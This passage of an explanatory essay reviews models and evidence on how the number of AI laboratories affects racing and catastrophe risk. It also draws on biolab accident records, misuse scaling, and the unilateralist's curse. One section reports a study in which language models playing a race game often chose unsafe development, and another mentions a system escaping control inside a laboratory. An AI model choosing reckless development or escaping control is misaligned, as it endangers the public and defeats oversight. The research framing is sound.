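The last column of the table shows what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain from AGI in markets below that size, but in larger markets they race even though the expected value of AGI is negative for them.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained why firms would try to build AGI despite expecting a loss in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the example with four firms, each can expect to lose 0.08 when AGI arrives, so all four would be better off if nobody built it. But if one firm quit and the other three carried on as before, it would still face the 27 per cent risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, so it could expect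 to lose 0.27.

The critical number in the simple model is 2 plus the prize divided by the loss from a disaster. It is three here because the prize and the loss are equal. If a disaster were ten times as bad as the prize is good, the critical number would be only 2.1, and three firms would be racing towards an expected loss. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reached a similar conclusion with two rivals. He uses his model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. He argues that such a race stops only if each side includes the loss from ruin in its own calculation.

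Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. In the simple model, giving every firm ten times the budget lowers the chance of disaster from 21.4 to 20.2 per cent with two firms, and raises it from 27.8 to 28.5 per cent with five. With three firms, the critical number in this model, the chance stays at 25 per cent.

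This is because richer firms develop AGI sooner, whichever of them wins. With two firms, even a firm that doesn't know whether it will win can expect to benefit from AGI on average. More money brings that benefit sooner, so the firm has less to gain from hurrying and can put a larger share of its money into safety. With five firms, a firm can expect AGI to leave it worse off on average. Since more money brings that loss sooner, the best the firm can do for itself is improve its chance of winning.

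These changes are small, though they could be larger under other assumptions. But they show why a limit on computing power, which would make every firm poorer, doesn't necessarily make the race safer. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda would rather limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

The three economists also think their model explains why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race. In a race with more than the critical number of developers, a firm would gladly accept a rule that slowed everyone down, although it gains nothing by slowing down alone. That is plausible, but a company might also want regulation because smaller competitors could not afford to comply with it. We can't tell from a company's public support for regulation which motive it has.

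### Adding laboratories with their own computers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, models laboratories that each have their own computers. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

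Faster development is more dangerous in this model, even though spending on safety stays the same, because safety research takes time. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A laboratory that hurries therefore knows less about how to make its systems safe when it reaches the most dangerous levels. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all the laboratories.

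Whether a laboratory will accept a month's delay depends on five quantities:

- N is the number of laboratories.
- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the industry's total hazard over the takeoff period would fall if every laboratory took one month longer.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a laboratory values the same profit if it comes a month later.
- κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. A month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ.
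- π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. Every laboratory that survives keeps an equal part of the rest.

An example with three level laboratories shows how these combine. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent and κ at 0.075, and makes the prize three times as valuable as what each laboratory keeps in any case. If that guaranteed part is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, and each laboratory can expect 1 plus a third of 3, which is 2. (π is therefore a half, since the prize is 3 out of a total of 6.)

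If one laboratory delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff of 2 by 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. Discounting reduces it by another 0.25 per cent. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the industry's total hazard by at least 2.75 percentage points. Because the laboratory is responsible for only a third of that hazard, its delay removes only a third of V, so V must be at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

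In general, a laboratory slows down only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side, which Gan calls the hurdle, rises with the number of laboratories for two reasons. First, each laboratory counts only 1/N of the danger that its haste would create if everyone behaved the same way. This hazard externality turns r into Nr. Second, each laboratory can take the prize from N − 1 rivals. π falls a little as laboratories are added, because the prize stays the same while each newcomer has some value of its own, but (N − 1)π still rises.

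| Laboratories | Nr (% a month) | κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth laboratory doesn't change the last three columns, because four laboratories already spend as much as they can on capability after setting aside 5 per cent for safety. If one rule held every laboratory to the same pace, the hurdle would be r alone, or 0.25 per cent a month.

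### How much weight the percentages can bear

None of these percentages is an estimate of real danger. The row for three laboratories is largely an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability. He then chose κ so that three laboratories would spend that share. The results for two and four laboratories come from the model, but they depend on these choices.

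The results depend heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes laboratories spend as little as half of their computing power on capability, because with so little danger to avoid, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push them above half. Gan argues that the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, and also calculates a version with 25 per cent. In that version, three racing laboratories accept a month's delay if V is only 1.7 per cent.

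The table also overstates the importance of the number of laboratories relative to other influences. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe with three laboratories is 75 per cent. Removing one laboratory lowers it to 53 per cent, while keeping all three and making the prize depend half as much on speed lowers it to 49 per cent. If the prize didn't depend on speed at all, the chance with three laboratories would be 12 per cent. A market in which customers easily switch to a later and better system could therefore be safer with three laboratories than a winner-take-all market with two.

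Laboratories respond to extra spending on safety by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If all three had to devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, they would raise the share for capability from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54 per cent.

### When every laboratory brings its own hazard

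In the version described so far, Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard by the number of laboratories, so four laboratories are as dangerous as two working at the same pace. This isolates how the number of laboratories affects their incentives, but it seems unrealistic, since a new laboratory brings more systems that could go wrong.

He therefore also considers a version in which each laboratory carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total. Each laboratory then takes into account the same share of the danger it creates, however many others there are. The prize stays the same size, so beyond three laboratories, each additional one leaves every laboratory with less to gain from speed. His formula gives hurdles of 7.5 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five.

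Each of four laboratories may therefore be slightly more careful than each of three. The total danger still rises with each added laboratory in every case Gan calculated, from one to five. If each laboratory remained as hazardous as before, adding a fourth would raise the total hazard by a third. Each of the four would have to become a quarter less hazardous to cancel that increase, and the small drop in the hurdle does not make them that much safer. Gan presents this as a numerical result for his scenario, and with other figures the extra caution might outweigh the hazard from the extra laboratory.

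The number of laboratories also affects how rivals respond when one of them slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In the main version of Gan's model, if N laboratories start out equal and one slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps in any case. If the prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps, a single rival slows down, two rivals don't react, and three would speed up if they were not already at their limit.

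When one laboratory slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. A single rival becomes the favourite and gains less from speeding up, but each of several rivals goes from a poor chance to a fair one and gains more. A large slowdown can lead several rivals to slow down too. If one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power.

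### Races to publish protein structures

Nobody can run these experiments with real AI laboratories, but researchers can study races between scientists. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams usually can't see how much progress their rivals have made, so no team has a visible lead, much as in a race between equally advanced developers.

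Structural biology is unusual because the quality of the work can be measured separately from its importance. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the study. The archive's software checks how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. A scientist who spends longer growing protein crystals or adjusting the model of the protein tends to get a better structure but risks being beaten.

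Hill and Stein first estimated how much attention each structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting. They then compared structures near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th):

- The promising structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, an increase of 60 per cent.
- Scientists finished them more than two months faster.
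- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The evidence suggests that competition caused at least part of this pattern. Important proteins may also be harder to work on, but controlling for the complexity of the proteins hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map protein shapes. These groups publish only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. If difficulty explained the pattern, it should have been just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker.

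In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein told some randomly chosen researchers in several fields that a project was more competitive and others that it was less competitive. Those who believed competition was intense expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is good evidence that competition makes people hurry, although the researchers only reported what they would do.

Scientists may also hurry more than they need to. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that projects in second place were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to a summary by iSchools, an association of university information schools. But the 877 structural biologists who answered a survey overestimated both the penalty for losing and the risk of losing, which they put at 27 per cent. If developers of dangerous technology make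 the same mistake, a new competitor could make them less careful than the models predict.

Most of the quality lost to haste in biology could be recovered, unlike the losses from an AI disaster that kills everyone. Later teams eventually recovered it by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per repeated experiment. Developers who understand that an AI disaster can't be undone might be more careful than biologists, but in the models they are still not careful enough, because most of the harm falls on others. Hill and Stein also compare more and less competitive projects, so their results don't measure how much difference a third or a tenth competitor makes.

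### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) did vary the number of competitors, but its players were AI language models. It used a game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tried on pairs of people, in which players choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Two small OpenAI models each played against copies of themselves in groups of three, four and five, making a total of 6,120 decisions in 180 races.

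| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models were most reckless with four companies, and neither became steadily more reckless as companies were added. The difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. The instructions describing how much a model's chief executive liked risk also mattered more than the number of companies. Across seven models in other races, changing the chief executive's description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

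Adding companies also changed the income from each round, so Pham and colleagues don't treat the table as a measurement of the effect of group size. Under their payment rule, if everyone plays Safe, each company's income apart from the prize is 0.33 a round with three companies, zero with four, and a loss of 0.2 with five. If everyone plays Unsafe, each earns 1.33, 1 and 0.8 respectively. The instructions also grew longer, and there was no matching set of two-company races.

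The models may not have understood the game either. When the researchers tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and gave the correct expected earnings only 17 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence for or against the theory, but it is a reason not to use simulated companies to predict what an extra real company would do.

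### When competitors have a reason to be safer

Companies in many industries compete on safety as well as speed. An airline with a bad safety record loses passengers to its rivals, and a company whose AI gives harmful advice may lose customers too. If buyers can recognise a safer product and are willing to switch to it, an extra competitor could lead all the companies to spend more on safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model's mistakes cost the agencies money through fines or damaged reputations. An agency can pay for extra safety training to reduce these mistakes. Fewer mistakes lower its costs and let it win business from the others.

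The competing firms generally spend more on safety than they would if they acted together to maximise the industry's profit. If their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, a small reduction in one firm's accident costs is worth 1.33 times as much to that firm as to the whole industry when there are two firms, and 2.33 times as much when there are five, because part of the firm's gain comes from its rivals. Taking business from rivals also drives laboratories to excessive speed in Gan's model. Competitors spend more than is best for the industry's profit on whatever wins them business, which can be safety if accidents drive customers away.

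Even in this favourable case, extra competitors don't make each firm spend more. Each firm sells less when more firms share the market, so it gains less from avoiding accidents. In the same example, a given reduction in accident costs is worth about a third less to each of five firms than to each of two. The provider has more reason to spend as firms are added, because one improvement to its model helps all its customers and it can charge more of them for it. But it gets only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may spend too little. In Tsoy's model, the safety of the final product tends to fall as firms are added, then rise once there are enough firms to make the provider's investment worthwhile.

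The firms in this model use an AI system, and its provider is the only developer. In the main model, Tsoy does not analyse competition between providers, and he excludes catastrophic risks. The accidents he considers are frequent enough for a firm to learn from, and they harm the firm that causes them. A catastrophe might happen without earlier accidents that customers could notice, and most of its victims might never have been customers.

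The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that companies have too little reason to stop people from using AI systems to make sexual images of others without consent, because the harm falls on the person depicted. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows that companies may profit from safe AI if the market or the fear of regulators demands it, but argues that fierce competition can distort this incentive. It proposes that laboratories work together on safety research.

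Rivals could also make one another safer by exposing faults. They have the skill to test a competitor's system and a commercial reason to publish what they find. If each rival independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of four rivals finds it is 76 per cent. A developer that expects such scrutiny may also test its own system more carefully before selling it.

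Rivals can expose faults only in systems they can test. A system that escapes control inside a laboratory does its damage before any competitor has tried it, and Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden capabilities suggests that firms are most tempted to race during this period of secrecy. A rival may also keep quiet about a fault that its own system shares. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025 and published the results, but they did so by agreement, which is better evidence for cooperation between rivals than for the benefits of competition.

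## How accidents and misuse add up over laboratories and people

A new laboratory can make the world more dangerous without changing how any other laboratory behaves. Even if nobody is racing or ahead, each laboratory has some chance of a serious accident every year, so adding another laboratory makes it more likely that an accident will happen somewhere.

Let p be the chance that one laboratory has such an accident in a year. Its chance of getting through the year safely is 1 − p. If accidents at different laboratories are independent, the chance of getting through n laboratory-years safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident is

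1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten laboratories that operate for 20 years complete 200 laboratory-years. If the chance of an accident in each laboratory-year, p, is 0.2 per cent, the chance of no accident in all 200 is 0.998^200, or 67 per cent, which leaves a 33 per cent chance of at least one. A hundred laboratories would reach the same 33 per cent in two years. While the overall risk is small, it stays close to n × p, where n is the number of laboratory-years, so doubling the number of laboratories nearly doubles the risk.

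Competition may raise p, and a fault that several laboratories share would break the assumption of independence. But the risk grows with n even without competition or shared faults.

### Risk per worker and risk per site

It is not obvious whether n should count people or sites. Some accidents, such as a needle prick, happen to individuals, so their risk depends on how many people do the work. The risk of accidents that affect a whole site, such as a ventilation failure, depends on the number of sites.

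Suppose 200 people work in ten laboratories of 20, and their government merges the laboratories into two of 100. The table shows the chance of at least one accident in 20 years.

| Source of the risk | Ten laboratories of 20 | Two laboratories of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each site has a 0.2% chance a year | 33% | 8% |
| Each worker has a 0.01% chance a year | 33% | 33% |

The merger cuts laboratory-years by four-fifths but leaves worker-years unchanged. If half of the original risk came from laboratories and half from workers, the total risk would fall from 33 to 21 per cent.

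Real accidents probably depend on both the number of people and the laboratories they work in. Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, write that most accidents with dangerous pathogens come from avoidable human error, which is a reason to estimate the risk from the number of workers. But managers decide how to train those workers and whether anyone may work alone, so the error rate per worker differs between sites. A merger could lower that rate if two good safety departments replaced ten mediocre ones.

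The risk of losing control of an AI seems to depend more on the number of laboratories than on the number of employees, because a thousand employees who share one model can lose control of only that model. The risk of insider theft depends more on how many employees have access.

### Infections in high-containment laboratories

Research on dangerous pathogens has some of the best accident records. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), with the strictest precautions at BSL-4 and the next strictest at BSL-3. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used two sets of American records to estimate the risk of experiments that make influenza viruses more contagious:

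- Reports to the government on "select agents", a list of closely regulated pathogens and toxins, show four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years. This is a rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
- The BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year.

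Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied these rates by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, which is 5 to 60 per cent in simple models. This gave a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the lowest values they assumed for infections and fatality give about 17 million deaths.

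The two infection rates are hard to reconcile, since the rate for one worker is five times the rate for a whole laboratory. The select-agent records cover about 70,000 person-years, which gives a rate of 0.006 per cent per person per year, about 165 times lower than the rate at the institute. Part of the difference may arise because the select-agent rate includes everybody with access, even people who rarely use it, while the institute's rate is based on hours actually worked. Even so, we can't tell from these records how much risk an extra worker adds.

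Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that their figures might be too low or too high. The four infections all happened at BSL-3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, so the true BSL-3 rate must be higher. On the other hand, most laboratories that do this kind of influenza research take more precautions than BSL-3 requires.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who does such experiments, thought the extra precautions made an enormous difference. None of the reported infections involved a virus, Fouchier argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, so he started from a rate below one in 70,000 person-years. He then made three reductions:

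- He assumed that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs reduce the risk at least tenfold, though he acknowledged that nobody knows the exact figure.
- He took off 65 per cent for vaccination.
- He took off 80 per cent of what remained for antiviral drugs given after an exposure.

A laboratory with ten workers would then have less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier also expected treated workers to shed a hundredth as much virus, quarantine to cut their contacts to a hundredth, and a virus adapted to ferrets to spread half as well in people. He concluded that an infected worker would infect others far less often than once in 33 billion years.

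This calculation has two weaknesses. First, the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't prove that the rate is tiny. If the true rate were 0.15 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no infections. Second, multiplying the reductions assumes that each safeguard still works when the others have failed. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take drugs or go into quarantine.

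Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that Fouchier had considered only one laboratory. Klotz's *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015) used the formula for at least one accident to estimate the chance that an infection escapes into the community within ten years. He applied it to 30 laboratories, his guess at the number doing such research worldwide.

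| Chance of escape per laboratory-year | Origin of the figure | One laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | US accident reports | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02% | Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% | Fouchier | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz was still concerned about the risk in the last row. If an escape had a 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that killed 140 million people, a 0.03 per cent chance of escape would mean 4,200 deaths on average, or 14 per laboratory per year. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) answered that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the rate to the precautions in a particular facility.

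The first row probably overstates the danger, because it counts each reported infection as an escape. American laboratories reported 11 infections with select agents from 2004 to 2010. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that none of these infections killed anyone or spread to another person. This is weak evidence about influenza, though, since none of the 11 involved a virus.

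The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004 and infected people. Some scientists think the influenza epidemic of 1977 also began with a laboratory strain. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, when containment was poor and researchers were testing strains on people.

### More laboratories and safer laboratories

Merler and colleagues cite a count of 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 in 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned. If all of them open, the number will have risen by about 80 per cent since 2011. There are also thousands of BSL-3 laboratories, though nobody knows the exact number.

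Most of these laboratories don't make pathogens more contagious, so the total is a poor guide to the risk of a pandemic. Cohen and colleagues cite a later estimate by Klotz for the 14 laboratories working on contagious forms of bird flu in 2017. He put the chance of at least one release in five years at 15.8 per cent, and of a pandemic at about 2.5 per cent. His stated rate of 0.3 per cent per laboratory-year would make the chance of a release 19 per cent, so he probably rounded the rate up from about 0.25 per cent.

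*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) describes how a worker with an undetected infection can carry a disease into the community. Routine testing could catch some of these infections, but high-containment laboratories do not usually do it. Cohen and colleagues simulated the effect of such testing if a worker caught a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. They modeled a community of 1,000 people, 20 of whom worked in the laboratory.

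Without routine testing, 42 per cent of the simulated infections grew into outbreaks of at least 50 people within 100 days. Testing every worker once a week reduced this to 30 per cent under pessimistic assumptions and 20 per cent under optimistic ones. Testing five times a week reduced it to 19 and 12 per cent respectively. Under the optimistic assumptions, weekly testing would therefore offset a doubling in the number of laboratories. The simulation leaves out false positives, which could make real laboratories reluctant to test so often.

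Scientists and governments have also tried to reduce n by stopping the riskiest work:

- In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 bird flu more contagious among mammals. They extended it to about a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts.
- In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for similar experiments. It lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a review framework, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.
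- In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous experiments of this kind until a new policy was ready.

A funding pause stops work only at laboratories that need the money. Klotz's guess of 30 laboratories was twice the number that the 2014 pause covered. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape a year, stopping half of them for ten years would reduce the chance of at least one escape in that time from 45 to 26 per cent. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) noted in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that there were no international rules for deciding whether such research should go ahead.

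### From accident to intent

Pathogens studied in laboratories can escape by accident or be released on purpose. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from an analysis of this research by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that an American accident would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so the article doubles the figure. It then multiplies by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research happens outside the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year, or 0.8 to 33 per cent over 50 years.

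Doubling the risk of accidents is a crude way to allow for misuse, because misuse depends on how many people have the necessary skill and materials, including people who work in no laboratory at all. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts those people directly. In his model, E people or groups can each end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, whether from malice, madness or incompetence. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

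(1 − P)^(Ey)

The chance of collapse reaches 50% after about 0.7/(EP) years, where E is the number of people able to cause it and P is the chance that each does so in a given year. Sotos, who was trying to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations, put today's E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. He then asked what would happen if biotechnology gave many more people the same power. To estimate how many might be able to use it, he counted the people who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were about 1.5 million, and almost 180,000 of them had written five or more.

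| Able to end civilisation (E) | Chance for each per year (P) | Time to a 1% chance of collapse | Time to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 14 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7 months | 39 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 10 years | 700 years |

The third row shows what Sotos's model implies if an invention gave all 180,000 people who publish regularly in the field the power to end civilisation. He didn't claim that they have that power today. He imagined a million hospital staff who routinely write genetic programs for patients and package them in viruses. To keep the chance of collapse below 1 per cent over ten years, each of them would need to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it in any given year, which he thought might be impossible given human nature.

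The calculation's accuracy depends on P, and nobody has data on it. The model also assumes that the first attempt always succeeds, whereas a real attacker might make a virus that spreads poorly or kills few people. The average can be misleading in a large population, because a single person among the million with both the skill and a firm intention to use it is dangerous even if the other 999,999 are harmless.

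Bostrom made a more general argument in 2019, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made them at home from common materials.

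According to Bostrom's hypothesis, technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, no state can reliably stop small groups from breaking its laws, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that almost any weapon would have a willing user. Bostrom considered much stronger policing, including extensive surveillance, and much stronger global government as possible remedies.

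These remedies could lead to domination by one ruler, because an authority able to watch everyone would be well placed to control them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, expects surveillance to increase risk by default. People in a world with a black ball might therefore have to choose between this danger and the danger from many users.

### The unilateralist's curse

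People can also do great harm while trying to help. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one of their examples, a team accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

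If each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. The chance was the same for the five states that might sabotage a leader by mistake. With 20 people, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the chance of misjudgement from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate equals the true value of the step plus a random error, which in their example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a person wrongly judges the step beneficial whenever their error is above +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is then about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. If the step is twice as harmful, the chance with five people is only 11 per cent. The unilateralist's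 curse is therefore strongest for steps that are harmful but could plausibly be beneficial.

The person who decides to act is the most optimistic one, and the most optimistic estimate tends to be further from the truth in a large group than in a small one. This happens even though adding people usually improves their average judgement, because their errors cancel out. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and brought in a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

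To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that makes people less willing to act alone. They might discuss the decision, defer to the group, or demand a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In one example, a person in a group of two should act alone only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support the principle. People who defied a consensus have also made discoveries and exposed abuses. The principle seems easiest to defend for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing a virus or publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model.

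### Whether more people also means more defenders

The main argument for a thousand equals is that more people with a technology can also mean more people who use it for defence. Suppose each of a thousand people has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching a catastrophic attack in a year. There would then be one attack a year on average. If the others stop 99 per cent of attacks, the chance of a catastrophe is still about 1 per cent a year, or 39 per cent over 50 years. The others would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attacks for the thousand to be no more dangerous than one such person whom nobody could stop.

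In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in several kinds of conflict, including land invasions and the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each person who searches for them has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. An attacker can use a flaw they have found only if no defender has found and repaired it. As attackers and defenders increase in equal numbers, the average number of usable flaws rises and then falls.

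| Attackers and defenders, each | Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 52% | 2.5 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 44 | 99% | 0.1 |

At first, extra attackers find flaws that the defenders have missed. Once both sides have found nearly every flaw, attackers have almost nothing left to exploit. Adding people therefore reduces the danger in this example, but only after a middle period in which the danger rises.

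The result depends on there being few enough flaws for defenders to find them all, and on each flaw being quick to repair. Sotos doubts that either condition holds in biology. An influenza A virus has about 880 million possible variants that differ from it in two letters of genetic code. Only a tiny fraction would behave differently, but each of those might need its own vaccine. A software company can send a repair to its customers overnight, whereas defenders against a pathogen must detect the attack, identify the pathogen, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute billions of doses before the disease spreads.

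Some defences work against many pathogens. Nielsen quotes an early proposal by Bostrom to speed up work on protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay work on biological weapons. But Nielsen points out that it is often hard to say which technologies are defensive. A missile shield might make the country it protects more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side before releasing a disease.

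### When the total stops growing

If p and the number of laboratories stay constant, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty over time. It can stay well below certainty if p keeps falling. Suppose ten laboratories each start with a 0.2 per cent annual risk of an accident and cut that risk by 10 per cent every year. The expected number of accidents is 0.02 in the first year and 0.018 in the second, and the total over all years is 0.2. The chance of ever having an accident is then about 18 per cent, even if the laboratories operate for ever.

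This works only if p falls faster than the number of laboratories rises. If p fell by the same 10 per cent a year while the number of laboratories grew by about 11 per cent, the total annual risk would stay constant, and an accident would eventually become almost certain. Likewise, safeguards against misuse would have to improve faster than access spreads.

Shared rules can also limit the total by requiring a majority's approval before anyone acts. At least three of the five people would then have to misjudge a harmful step for it to be taken. The chance of this is 0.9 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if each can act alone. Adding people to the vote would reduce the chance further, whereas adding people who can act alone increases it.

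The voting rule has to cover everyone who can take the step. If a sixth person has the same 10 per cent chance of misjudging it and does not accept the vote, the chance that somebody takes the step rises from 0.9 per cent to about 11 per cent. A rule requiring unanimous consent has the opposite fault, because one mistaken member can block a beneficial step.

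## When parallel research spreads risk and when it multiplies it

A world with ten laboratories has more chances of an accident than a world with one, but it also has more chances of finding a cure or a safe design. Whether extra projects help depends on which event decides the outcome:

- One success may be enough. If three teams work on a vaccine, the world needs only one that works, so extra teams help.
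- One failure may be enough. If three teams store a virus that could start a pandemic, any one of them can let it out, so extra teams hurt.
- Harm may follow only if everyone fails. If three monitoring systems watch for an outbreak, people are in danger only when all three miss it, so extra systems protect.

Suppose three AI projects each have a 30 per cent chance of producing a safe design and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one safe design is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 per cent. The chance that all three cause disasters is 0.05^3, or about 0.01 per cent.

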